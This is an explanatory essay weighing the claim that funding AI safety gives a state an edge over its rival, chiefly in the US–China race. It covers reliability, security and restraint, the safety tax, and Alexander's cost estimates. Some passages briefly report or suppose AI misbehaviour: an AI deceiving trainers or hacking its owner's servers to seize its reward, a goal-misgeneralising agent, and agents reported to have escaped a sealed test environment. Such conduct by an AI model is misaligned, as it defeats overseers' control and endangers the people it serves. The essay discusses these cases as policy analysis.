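# Arguing for AI safety as a strategic advantage between rival states

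## What the argument claims and whom it addresses

Advocates of AI safety often tell governments that safe AI is stronger AI, so a state should pay for safety even if it cares only about staying ahead of its rival. In most versions of this "advantage argument", the two rivals are the United States and China.

Suppose an adviser tells a defence minister that, within a few years, both their own army and a rival's will leave supply planning, surveillance and parts of targeting to AI systems. The adviser predicts that their own systems will follow officers' orders, while the rival's will occasionally pursue some other goal, and nobody on the rival's side will know when until the fighting starts. The adviser concludes that the country whose AI obeys orders will win, so the minister should fund the research that makes AI obey. Because this argument doesn't mention human extinction, ethics or what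 happens to the other country, a minister who finds those concerns far-fetched can still accept it.

The minister does have to accept, though, that safety work makes AI more useful to a state and that the state paying for the work benefits more from it than its rival does. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

A more modest claim often appears alongside the advantage argument, that safety will not lose a country the race. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, argued that safety testing costs too little, compared with training a model, to slow American companies down. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander judged the effect of safety on the race so small that he could not tell whether it helps or hurts. Even if they are right, low cost alone does not give a minister who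 wants only to win a reason to pay for safety.

### The terms

An AI race is a competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to have the most capable AI and to use it first. Analysts use the word more loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no single definition of a race. Several of its contributors think of a sprint towards a weapon that nobody has yet defined, and its editors cite an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the two countries. Whether both countries are racing is also open to dispute. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as a sign of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in America. But they do not think China is yet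 determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be less capable than superintelligence but would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Much of the literature on the race is about who develops AGI first.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so the frontier moves as the technology advances, and a country that stops improving its models can fall behind it.

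Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that researchers do not really know what goals today's systems have, if they have any, so most current work settles for making them behave as intended. But a system can behave as intended in tests without having learned the intended goal. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand edge anyway. It had learned to go right, which tests on the original courses could not have revealed because the coin was always there. Making such an agent faster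 would only get it to the wrong place sooner, so a more capable system can be worse if it has the wrong goal.

A strategic advantage is a gain in military, economic or political power relative to a rival. Most of the difficulty with the argument comes from the requirement that the gain be relative to a rival.

The safety tax, which many writers call the alignment tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe equivalent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a burden of computing and time that slows development. If the safe version of a model takes three months longer to build and does its job slightly worse, the delay and the lost performance are the tax. If the safe version does the job better, the tax is negative, and the state that skipped the safety work is at a disadvantage.

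### Reliability, security and restraint

"Safety" covers at least three kinds of work, and the advantage argument fits them unequally.

Reliability work makes a system do its job correctly and predictably. In 1991 a timing error in the software of an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran let an incoming Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter. Fixing faults like these makes the weapon both safer and more effective, so ministers need no persuading to fund the work. Most alignment research also counts as reliability work, though it fits the category less easily than the Patriot fixes do. CNAS distinguishes a system that is merely unreliable, which improves as it becomes more capable, from one that has learned the wrong objective, which may pass every test and then fail in the field.

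Security work protects models and data against theft, tampering and misuse. The obvious thing to protect is a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, because anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. A laboratory does security work, for example, when it moves its weights onto servers that no foreign intelligence service can reach.

Another kind of measure is restraint, which means delaying, limiting or giving up a capability or its use. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Moonshot, a Chinese company, reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. That may well have been wise, but a government that wanted the model for hacking got a weaker tool, which is a loss if it measures everything by its power over a rival.

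The argument is therefore easy to make for reliability and security. For restraint, an advocate has to show that something else makes up for the lost capability, such as sales to customers abroad who want a model that cannot attack them. An advocate who persuades the minister with the story of the Patriot still needs a separate argument for a six-month pause, because a pause is restraint. In practice, the categories overlap. A month of testing before release is reliability work if it finds a fault that engineers can fix, but it is also restraint because the system goes unused during that time.

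### Four routes to an advantage

Safety could help a state against its rival in four ways.

The most direct advantage is better performance. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it to make models less harmful, and companies adopted it because it also made the models much better at their tasks. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* builds its case on this example and ten more recent ones. AE Studio does alignment research and wants Washington to fund more of it, so its selection of examples calls for some caution. It concedes that not every technique will bring enough benefit to make up for the resources it takes.

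Safety can also help a developer or army get permission to deploy a system, even if it makes the system no better at its job. That permission may depend on a regulator, a company board or a frightened public. In *Want to win the AGI race?*, Aschenbrenner expected this to become the binding constraint on AGI, the last obstacle once everything else was ready. He reasoned that nobody would let a developer release a system that experts gave a ten per cent chance of destroying humanity. Armies also restrict AI, for example by letting it analyse intelligence with limited data or draft plans without authority to carry them out. CNAS expects those limits to become a greater disadvantage as the systems improve. Better alignment would give commanders grounds to lift them. How much this helps against a rival depends on the rival's own restrictions. If the rival has none, alignment only removes a disadvantage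 created by the state's own caution.

Users and allies are slower to trust a system, and no authority can order them to. Soldiers can decline to rely on a system they have permission to use. An ally can decline to connect its air defences to it, and the deaths of the Tornado's crew would have been a reason to decline. Third countries choosing between American and Chinese AI may pick the one whose behaviour they can check. This route depends on outsiders being able to see the safety work.

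The fourth route is protecting a lead against theft, and it rests on security alone. Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) compares research spending without cybersecurity to pouring water into a leaky bucket. *Summary of Situational Awareness* reports that Aschenbrenner made a stronger claim earlier, in June 2024, that safety efforts in the United States will matter little if somebody else steals the weights of an AGI. Of the four routes, this one leads most directly to a relative gain, because a state that prevents theft keeps its advances to itself. It is worth most to the side with more to steal, and much less to a state trying to catch up.

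The routes can also conflict, because trust and permission require outside inspection, which can undermine the secrecy that protection requires. CNAS hopes that cryptographic methods will let developers prove how they trained a model without revealing the details, but it also says that adapting those methods to protect trade secrets is the harder part.

### Absolute and relative advantage

A state gains an absolute advantage when its AI improves, and a relative advantage when its AI improves more than its rival's. RLHF, for example, made models far more useful, but by AE Studio's own account the major laboratories all use it because they have to, so it puts none of them ahead of the others.

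A small formula makes the point exact. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state in a race as valuing its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's:

U(A) = m(A) − ψ · m(B)

Here m(A) and m(B) are the capabilities of states A and B, and ψ (psi), a positive number, measures how much A minds B's strength. Suppose a safety technique adds d to the capability of each state that adopts it. A gains d if it keeps the technique to itself, but only d · (1 − ψ) if B adopts it too. When ψ equals 1, A cares only about the gap between them, so shared adoption gains it nothing. When ψ is greater than 1, A considers itself worse off than before the technique existed, even though its own systems work better.

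The advantage argument therefore works only if the rival fails to learn the technique, learns it late, or can't use it. Aschenbrenner anticipated a possible consequence in a footnote, where he wondered whether valuable alignment methods would become trade secrets. That would suit the minister much better than anyone who wants all AI to be safe, whoever builds it.

Advocates and opponents of the advantage argument disagree about how alignment affects capability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses the same model to consider what happens if alignment slows the growth of capability, and finds that each state then cuts its safety effort to the minimum it can survive with. Advocates assume instead that alignment speeds up useful capability. The two sides cannot both be right about the same piece of safety work, but advocates could easily be right about reliability and opponents about restraint.

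### Three audiences

Most of the essays address the writer's own government, and nearly all of those address Washington. Their success would show in budgets, procurement rules and guarded laboratories that would not otherwise exist. The US Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If the argument worked, a later strategy would drop that sentence, or at least spending would no longer reflect it. A minister's speech calling safety a source of strength would not count as success if the minister then funded only speed.

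The argument is harder to make to the rival government, because Beijing would hardly take an American as sincere for advising it that safety research will help it beat America. But officials there can reach a similar conclusion themselves. At Davos in 2025, the Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to driving on an expressway, where a driver who is unsure of the brakes will not feel safe pressing the accelerator. According to the official account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he also said that China would not engage in excessive international competition. He therefore made the point that safety lets a country go faster, but left out the claim that it helps the country beat a rival. The argument succeeds with this audience if the rival spends on safety for its own reasons, with or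 without a treaty. Advocates want this even though it shrinks their own country's advantage, because a runaway system would not stay within one country's borders.

Some writers address both governments at once. Thorbecke thinks that appeals to each side's self-interest may achieve more than an agreement from above, and she remarks that the fastest race car is useless if the brakes fail. If both governments accept this argument and act on it equally, both end up with safer AI and neither gains the promised advantage. That is the best outcome available for an advocate whose real concern is a catastrophe, but it disappoints a minister who funded safety in order to win, unless the adviser promised only that the country would be better off than before.

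### Chronology

- 2018: Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race could encourage corner-cutting on safety and raise the risk of conflict.
- 29 March 2023: Aschenbrenner published his essay on winning the AGI race. His longer series, *Situational Awareness*, followed in June 2024.
- 19 August 2024: the Center for AI Policy published its essay. Wilson's appeared on 14 November.
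- 21 January 2025: Ding spoke at Davos. AE Studio's essay came out shortly after the Paris AI summit that winter, and Alexander's in November.
- 24 March 2026: CNAS released *Off Target*.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment. By 7 August The National Interest (2026) was carrying a commentary that put the blame on the people who had designed the test.
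- September 2026: Trump and Xi met again, in Washington. The same month brought a report of a first break-out by Google's AI and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, both of which appear in the bibliography of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: the two presidents met for the third time that year, in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their earlier meetings had produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks.

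## The case that the safer side wins

The advocates' essays each supply part of the advantage argument. In its strongest form, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A state wins the race by using very capable AI, and AI that pursues other goals is no use to it. The Center for AI Policy therefore calls safety "a required element of geopolitical power".
2. Even if a government would accept the risk, other people will stop it from deploying AI of doubtful safety. Aschenbrenner warns that "ambiguity could be fatal to your ability to press ahead".
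3. Today's methods cannot control AI that is smarter than its makers, or prove that anyone controls it. Aschenbrenner nonetheless considers alignment "a solvable problem".
4. The research need not cost speed, because alignment techniques, according to AE Studio, "can enhance capabilities rather than hinder them".
5. The state that solves the problem first gains on its rival. AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, promises America "lasting technological dominance" if it does so, in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*.

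Therefore a state that wants nothing except to beat its rival should pay for alignment research now.

The argument requires only one of its first two premises, because a state has reason to fund alignment if disobedient AI is useless or if nobody will let it deploy AI it can't vouch for. It also requires the fifth premise, which these writers spend the least time defending.

### Permission to deploy

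Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, wants America to win and wrote for people who want the same. He fears that if China built AGI first, economic growth of more than 30 per cent a year could give it a decisive lead and let it spread authoritarian rule. But he thinks people who favour a reckless race imagine adding one powerful model to today's world and forget that everybody else will react to it.

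Aschenbrenner expects the reaction to start with public alarm. By March 2023, the misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had reached the front page of the *New York Times*. People were also frightened by a report that GPT-4 had used a hired worker to get past a captcha, a test meant to keep bots out. He predicted far worse scares, such as a demonstration of AI designing a biological weapon or copying itself across the internet.

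Alarm then brings scrutiny from journalists, employees, regulators and the national security establishment. He asks whether a company's board would approve a release while newspapers were reporting that many serious experts expected it to hurt people. He also asks readers to imagine seeking US Food and Drug Administration approval for a drug with the same risks.

At that point the developer has to show that its system is safe, and Aschenbrenner doubts that it could. Current methods such as RLHF rely on human judges, who cannot assess 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to understand, so the methods fail when the stakes are highest. A developer might improvise and succeed, but if asked whether its AGI would go haywire, it could still only answer "probably not". Because a lucky success would therefore give the developer no advantage, Aschenbrenner wants a solution good enough to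 produce a broad consensus. In his companion essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he expects the solution to come from experiments rather than mathematical proofs. That makes consensus harder to reach, because a result from one model may not hold for the next.

The argument does not depend on fear of extinction. Aschenbrenner points out that a company could hardly deploy a future GPT-7 across the economy if it could not ensure that the model obeyed the law. A reader of the essay, signing as "deep", put this in economic terms, saying that the more safety worries limit deployment, the more safety work becomes a complement to capability work, something a developer needs before its powerful model is worth anything.

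He cites covid as evidence that society will react. In February 2020 he and others were frightened, and despaired that no one else seemed to be paying attention. A few weeks later America locked down. He concedes that the response was incompetent and that the lockdowns may have done more harm than good. He expects the response to AGI to be just as bad, and admits that it might achieve nothing. But a clumsy response is enough for his argument, and an overly cautious one would make a convincing alignment solution even more valuable.

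The comparison supports his claim that indifference can turn into drastic action within weeks, but it is weaker support for the idea that proof of safety is what lifts restrictions. People also tired of lockdowns, and a public that tired of worrying about AI might let a developer deploy without any proof.

Events in 2026 partly support his view. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, a speaker recalled 2025 as "kind of a dead year for safety" in Washington. As late as March 2026, he added, Trump officials would have thought it crazy to suggest holding back an American model. In April, after Anthropic produced its Mythos model, they held one back. But if officials were afraid of what hackers might do with a model, better alignment would not have reassured them, since a model that follows its user's instructions would also follow a hacker's.

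The larger difficulty for Aschenbrenner is that the government he hopes to persuade can influence how strict the scrutiny will be. It could fund alignment research until the public was satisfied, but it would be quicker to overrule the public in the name of national security. Aschenbrenner's best answer, given in a footnote, is that alignment would still be enormously valuable even if safety worries turned out to be a big barrier in only half of all possible futures.

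### Control as a condition of victory

The Center for AI Policy argues that a state with unaligned AI would not have won even if everyone allowed it to deploy that AI, because automated scientists give a country no advantage unless they pursue its goals. The Center was responding to Aschenbrenner's later view that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists will be inventing weapons day and night. *Summary of Situational Awareness* still lists alignment among his priorities, as difficult but probably doable.

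Like Aschenbrenner, the Center expects current training to fail once AI is smarter than its trainers. It compares the trainers to parents who can easily catch a small child in a clumsy lie, but not a teenager who tells them what they want to hear and then sneaks out of the house. An AI told to break into enemy servers might break into its owner's instead, because that was the easiest way to control its own reward. An AI told to design biological weapons might release a plague at home. The Center concludes that it would not matter if China got to such a system first, and compares the system to a missile that explodes on the launch pad.

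This is the most extreme form of the performance route, in which alignment decides whether capability counts for anything. It is convincing for a system that would turn on its owner, but much less so for one that merely makes mistakes. The Center treats chatbots that invent peace treaties and machines that deceive their trainers as stages of one problem, but an army can benefit from software that is wrong one time in twenty if it chooses the task carefully and checks the results. The missile comparison also understates the danger of a rival's failure. Rosenblatt writes that unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as AI built in China, and an unaligned Chinese system would presumably threaten it too. If so, America has a reason to want China's AI aligned even though the two countries are in a race.

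*AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), published two months later by the Center for AI Policy, defended the more modest claim that compulsory safety tests would not make America lose its lead. It defined a lead as being ahead in innovation, turning innovation into economic growth, and fielding better military technology. Wilson, the Center's senior policy analyst, estimated that a high-quality set of tests would cost about $235,000, which is 0.12 per cent of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training Gemini and 0.3 per cent of the $78 million for GPT-4. Her figure covers only running the tests. She also wants Congress to stop companies from releasing a model that fails until they have reduced the risk, and that delay could cost far more than the tests.

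The Center argues that safety helps growth by building trust. Wilson compares AI with aviation and food, where customers buy because they expect testing to have made the products safe. She reports that only 5 per cent of American businesses were using AI and only 39 per cent of Americans would trust it at work. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also puts trust and wide deployment ahead of speed, but says China may already be years ahead on deployment, so this approach does not automatically favour America.

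On military power, the Center says that the tests would apply only to public releases and that security agencies could get the models earlier through private partnerships. This conflicts with the missile example. If unaligned AI is most dangerous in a weapon, a rule that lets the armed forces take models before testing does not address the main danger. The Center's list of better ways to compete with China contains immigration reform, training for business users and easier military contracting, but no safety research.

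The US government has since adopted part of the testing idea. According to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026), a federal body announced in May 2026 that it would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The Center had wanted a law, but the companies agreed voluntarily, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

### Alignment that pays for itself

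AE Studio tries to argue that the safer side wins without assuming that the public fears AI or that AI systems will turn against people. It relies almost entirely on the claim that safety work improves performance. Most of the ten studies it cites alongside RLHF concern techniques that help models check or correct answers. It illustrates its case with two analogies that lead to rather different conclusions.

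The "military-grade engineering" in its title refers to the F-16. A group known as the Lightweight Fighter Mafia wanted a small, agile aircraft, but military leaders who preferred heavy, well-armed fighters dismissed the idea as naive. The F-16 outperformed heavier aircraft in combat, and air forces around the world adopted it without caring about the theory behind it. Rosenblatt expects buyers to choose aligned AI the same way, because it works better.

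Another version of the essay uses clean energy instead. Sustained research brought the price of solar power down from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than 30 cents. In 2015 the conservative city of Georgetown, Texas, switched entirely to renewable power after working out that it would be cheaper and its price more stable.

In the F-16 analogy, the constraint makes the product better almost from the start. Solar power was more expensive than the alternatives for decades before it became cheaper, and a state in a race may not have decades. A government can also decide which countries may buy its fighters, whereas solar power became cheap for America's rivals as well. Rivals could likewise use alignment techniques if researchers publish them, as AE Studio wants. It proposes that government-funded projects share partial results openly, and it praises how the whole field gains when more organisations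 contribute. This openness is a sensible way to make AI safe, but it works against the promise of dominance.

The research programme would follow the example of DARPA, the Pentagon agency that pays for risky projects other funders avoid. AE Studio wants the government to back many unorthodox alignment ideas at once, in the expectation that most will fail and a few will matter a great deal. Rosenblatt's newspaper article asks for a Manhattan Project on the same lines. AE Studio adds three measures that could start sooner:

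- The government would offer computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods or openly show that they are testing new ones. Companies that did neither would pay no penalty.
- AI agents would carry out alignment research in large numbers. AE Studio thinks this would be worth the money even if only about 1 per cent of their output were remotely useful.
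- Data centres on federal land, or with federal funding, would set aside a share of their computing power for "capability-friendly" alignment research.

### What Republican lawmakers heard

AE Studio had been trying the message out before the 2024 election. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes its months of meetings with members of the House task force on AI, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers. AE Studio began by explaining how little anyone understands about how models work internally and how predictably models improve with scale. It reports that this regularly made listeners suddenly realise the matter was serious. Examples of weak security at the leading laboratories and of Chinese theft of intellectual property made it urgent. The lawmakers then started suggesting remedies themselves, including more money for the government's AI Safety Institute, and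 were receptive to a public-private effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

AE Studio attributes much of this to who delivers the message. In its survey of alignment researchers and members of the effective altruism movement, more than 98 per cent of respondents did not identify as conservative. It advises sending real conservatives rather than people posing as them. By February 2025 it was reporting that conservatives engaged well with the substance when visitors did not talk down to them.

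These are a lobbyist's accounts of its own meetings, without names, votes or budgets. They also leave it unclear what persuaded the lawmakers. AE Studio says lawmakers consistently responded well to the themes of technological supremacy and national security, so they may have accepted that China is dangerous without accepting that alignment is the way to beat it. AE Studio is open about its own interest, saying it was at first reluctant to recommend neglected research in Washington because it does such research itself, and became more direct after people advised it to.

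It also acknowledges that many of its ideas depend on alignment making systems more capable. It stresses this possibility partly because, in its view, the Republican government would never tolerate a significant safety tax. That explains why an advocate would want the tax to be negative, but it isn't evidence that the tax is negative.

### The appeal to both sides

In her Bloomberg column of December 2026, Thorbecke starts from what each side already fears. She writes that the Chinese Communist Party is obsessed with control. Its officials may dismiss talk of extinction as American fearmongering, but they have little reason to release autonomous machines that could weaken the party's grip on power. In Silicon Valley, the pressure is financial. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely, and the companies can't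 satisfy investors with models they are afraid to sell.

The American half of this is Aschenbrenner's permission route, with investors added. In September, Thorbecke had already warned that a sudden loss of confidence in AI would devastate markets, and urged investors in both countries to demand published safety tests. The Chinese half fits none of the routes to an advantage, because the party would be protecting itself from its own machines rather than gaining on America.

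Her version therefore doesn't need the fifth premise, but without it she can't promise victory. She dislikes describing every development in technology as a race. She suggests only that if the two countries insist on competing, they could compete over who can tame the technology.

Rosenblatt wants American supremacy, but he also wants Washington to avoid moves that would force China to see AI as a zero-sum race. He cites President Xi's statement that AI must remain controllable as a sign that Beijing takes the danger seriously, though AE Studio advises some skepticism about such statements.

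### Paying for safety and getting capability

One reader of AE Studio's clean-energy essay asked whether a government could tell safety work from capability work. If alignment research attracts subsidies, AI companies have a strong incentive to relabel their existing capability work as alignment research.

AE Studio's plan contains a partial safeguard, since companies could qualify by showing publicly that they had tested new safety techniques. But officials would find it hard to police a reserve of computing power for "capability-friendly" alignment research, because such research by definition also improves the model. Another reader, more sympathetic to the essay, pointed out that the same training methods often serve both alignment and capability. AE Studio accepts that capability research sometimes helps alignment by accident, but says this is too unreliable to depend on.

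Companies adopted RLHF without a subsidy, and they can be expected to do the same with any technique that pays for itself. Public money therefore makes the most difference for alignment research with no early commercial return. Even with honest labelling, the claim that safety improves performance is least useful in justifying that research. AE Studio's case for neglected research is stronger here than its case from performance, because it rests on the chance that a few unlikely ideas will greatly reduce dangerous behaviour.

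### From present systems to stronger ones

A more basic objection is that techniques which improve today's models may do nothing to control much stronger ones. Aschenbrenner and the Center for AI Policy both make this point about training that depends on human judgement. They argue for urgency because present methods will fail, while AE Studio's evidence is that present methods work well. An advocate who uses both arguments has to explain why the success of present methods is evidence of how much of a burden new ones would be.

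In its conservative case, AE Studio quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that its alignment work enhanced the capabilities of large models, and infers that aligned behaviour may be just another capability. A critic replied that the *ability* to behave well is a capability, but the *tendency* to do so isn't. A spy in a ministry, for example, knows how a loyal official behaves but isn't loyal. Weak models often lack the ability, so teaching them to follow instructions makes them both safer and more useful. A superintelligence would already have the ability, and the critic saw no reason to expect that giving it the right tendency would also make it more capable.

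The same critic doubted that the safety tax can be negative at all. Let C be the lowest cost of building any system with a given level of capability, and let C* be the lowest cost of building an aligned one. Every aligned system is also a system, so the aligned one can never be cheaper than the cheapest of all:

tax = C* − C ≥ 0

AE Studio can answer that developers don't always know the cheapest way to build something, and alignment research sometimes finds it. A safe model may then beat the unsafe one they would otherwise have built. But once the technique is known, a rival with no interest in safety can use it too, and the alignment tax rises back to zero or higher.

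AE Studio concedes much of the technical point. In a footnote to the clean-energy version, it calls methods like those in its ten studies "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for aligning superintelligent systems, and adds that more capable models may have more ways to get around human oversight. The version on its own website lacks this footnote. One reader objected that the argument assumes superintelligence is not coming too soon. A defender of the essay replied that he did not know whether there was time but hoped there was, and thought the attempt worthwhile.

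The disagreement about politics is easier to test. AE Studio had thought it a safe bet that Republicans would not accept a real safety tax. The critic wanted lawmakers to hear that AI development will probably have to slow down, and offered odds of at least ten to one that Republicans would accept such a tax before researchers found a negative safety tax for AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. When the Trump administration held back a model in April 2026, it accepted a safety tax in the form of a delay.

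## The case that safety costs the lead

On 13 September 2026, five months after his officials held back an American model, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that he did not want the AI industry to slow down. He said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Townhall, *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, 2026). He allowed that the government could add guardrails, but he thought people were warning of things that won't happen. The next day, he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

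Others had made the same objection before him. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's greatest risk. He wanted American companies to build as fast as they could and borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told a hearing in May 2025 that America would beat China by out-innovating it, and that European-style rules would only burden American developers. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

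### From a small delay to a lost race

The objection succeeds only if safety rules slow America enough to matter, China does not slow down too, and second place is so bad that no gain in safety could make up for it.

The worry is that testing delays add up, even if a single two-week delay would hardly matter to a company that is months ahead. Suppose a rule delays every new model by two weeks, and a company builds four models a year, each with help from the one before. The company loses eight weeks a year, so a seven-month lead is gone in under four years.

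Modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that itself wants AI development to slow down, gives some support to this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considered a rule that would bar companies from using a new model for AI research until 60 to 90 days after they had built it. In the group's model, the rule delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer than the waiting period itself. Lifland stresses that these are medians with high uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement. Still, delays seem to compound, though less dramatically than a politician might fear.

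The assumption that China would carry on rests partly on how hard this would be to detect. In *akash s shortform*, akash quotes a statement, evidently from an AI developer, that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and that whoever keeps going while others pause could inherit the lead. Even a sincere Chinese promise to slow down would therefore do little to reassure Washington unless someone could verify it.

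Trump's officials are as firmly against coming second in AI as he is. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China led in AI, "nothing else would matter". Trump also argued that winning would help to deal with the dangers of AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue, Trump downplays* (2026). If he is right, a lead would help protect against those dangers as well as bring power.

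Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks this part of the case is asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. A Chinese system that could break into American weapons and infrastructure would be a serious advantage if no American system could stop it, but a better benchmark score in September might not matter by October. Someone who believes any lead is decisive will refuse even a tiny delay, while someone who believes only a large and lasting gap matters can consider how much would be lost by delaying.

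### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander asked in November 2025, on Astral Codex Ten, whether AI safety would make America lose its lead over China. He accepts that America is in a race and should win it. He starts from America's ten-to-one advantage in compute, the total processing power of each country's AI chips, which he estimates puts America one to two years ahead.

He then estimates the cost of what safety advocates were asking for. The leading bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help build biological weapons, and tell the government if they could. Two nonprofits that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend by his estimate about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He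 budgets $25 million for a big company to do the same work. Since training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, the tests would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves and suggested a figure ten times higher, so he settles on 1 per cent.

As far as he could learn, the next demands would be for outside audits and a way to verify the location of chips. He adds perhaps another 1 per cent to the cost of training for these. If training costs 2 per cent more in total, a model that would have been ten times the size of China's best would instead be about 9.8 times the size.

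Alexander leaves the loss in units of compute, but his own figures convert it into time. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and smaller advantages count in proportion to their logarithms, then:

time lost = log₁₀(1.02) × (1 to 2 years) ≈ 3 to 6 days

He compares this with the effect of chip exports. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had projected how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Washington also allowed the chip sales then under discussion, about twice as much. By the same conversion, a fall from ten times to twice as much would shorten America's lead by eight to seventeen months.

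Alexander aims this comparison at people such as David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who opposed safety regulation while working to loosen controls on chip sales. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't change how much safety rules slow AI development, and it wouldn't apply to an official who opposed both the rules and the chip sales.

He concedes that some AI regulation could hurt. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would require schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in their decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. That burden on thousands of small users could slow adoption, and China hopes to win by adopting slightly worse AI faster. By contrast, the safety bills whose costs he estimated apply to a few very rich companies.

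He also thinks the tiny effect might be positive. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their model weights, which should help keep out Chinese spies, and a chip-tracking system built for some future treaty would expose smugglers in the meantime. Both examples are security measures, so they don't build a reputation for restraint.

### What has changed since

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a newer estimate, from IFP, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. This estimate compares laboratories, while Alexander compared countries, but it suggests that his ten-to-one figure was not too high.

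Other estimates of the American lead are shorter than his one to two years. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk would add two months, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that China recovers roughly half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

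These corrections barely change the estimate. If a 16-fold advantage amounts to a 13-month lead, a 2 per cent rise in training costs would shorten America's lead by about three days, and even a 20 per cent rise would shorten it by less than a month.

The demands, however, now go beyond what the estimate covers. In a 30 November 2026 sequel to his September essay, Amodei asked for a waiting period like the one Lifland modelled. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he also wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models with inadequate safeguards. A waiting period can't be expressed as a percentage of the training bill, because a company can't buy back the lost time. If China did not also slow down, Lifland's delay of three and a half to five months would use up at least half of a seven-month lead.

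Alexander's 2 per cent estimate leaves out a long pause, because most supporters of a pause want China to pause too, under a treaty. That is true of the campaigners he quotes, but an opponent can reply that Washington might adopt a pause without a treaty, and that six months would use up nearly the whole lead. Even a mutual pause might favour China. Alexander notes in a footnote that America is building models while China is learning to make chips, so a treaty that stopped only model-building would leave China stronger when it expired. He expects China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035, after which America could no longer count on the advantage that makes his 2 per cent look small.

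### A lead as a budget

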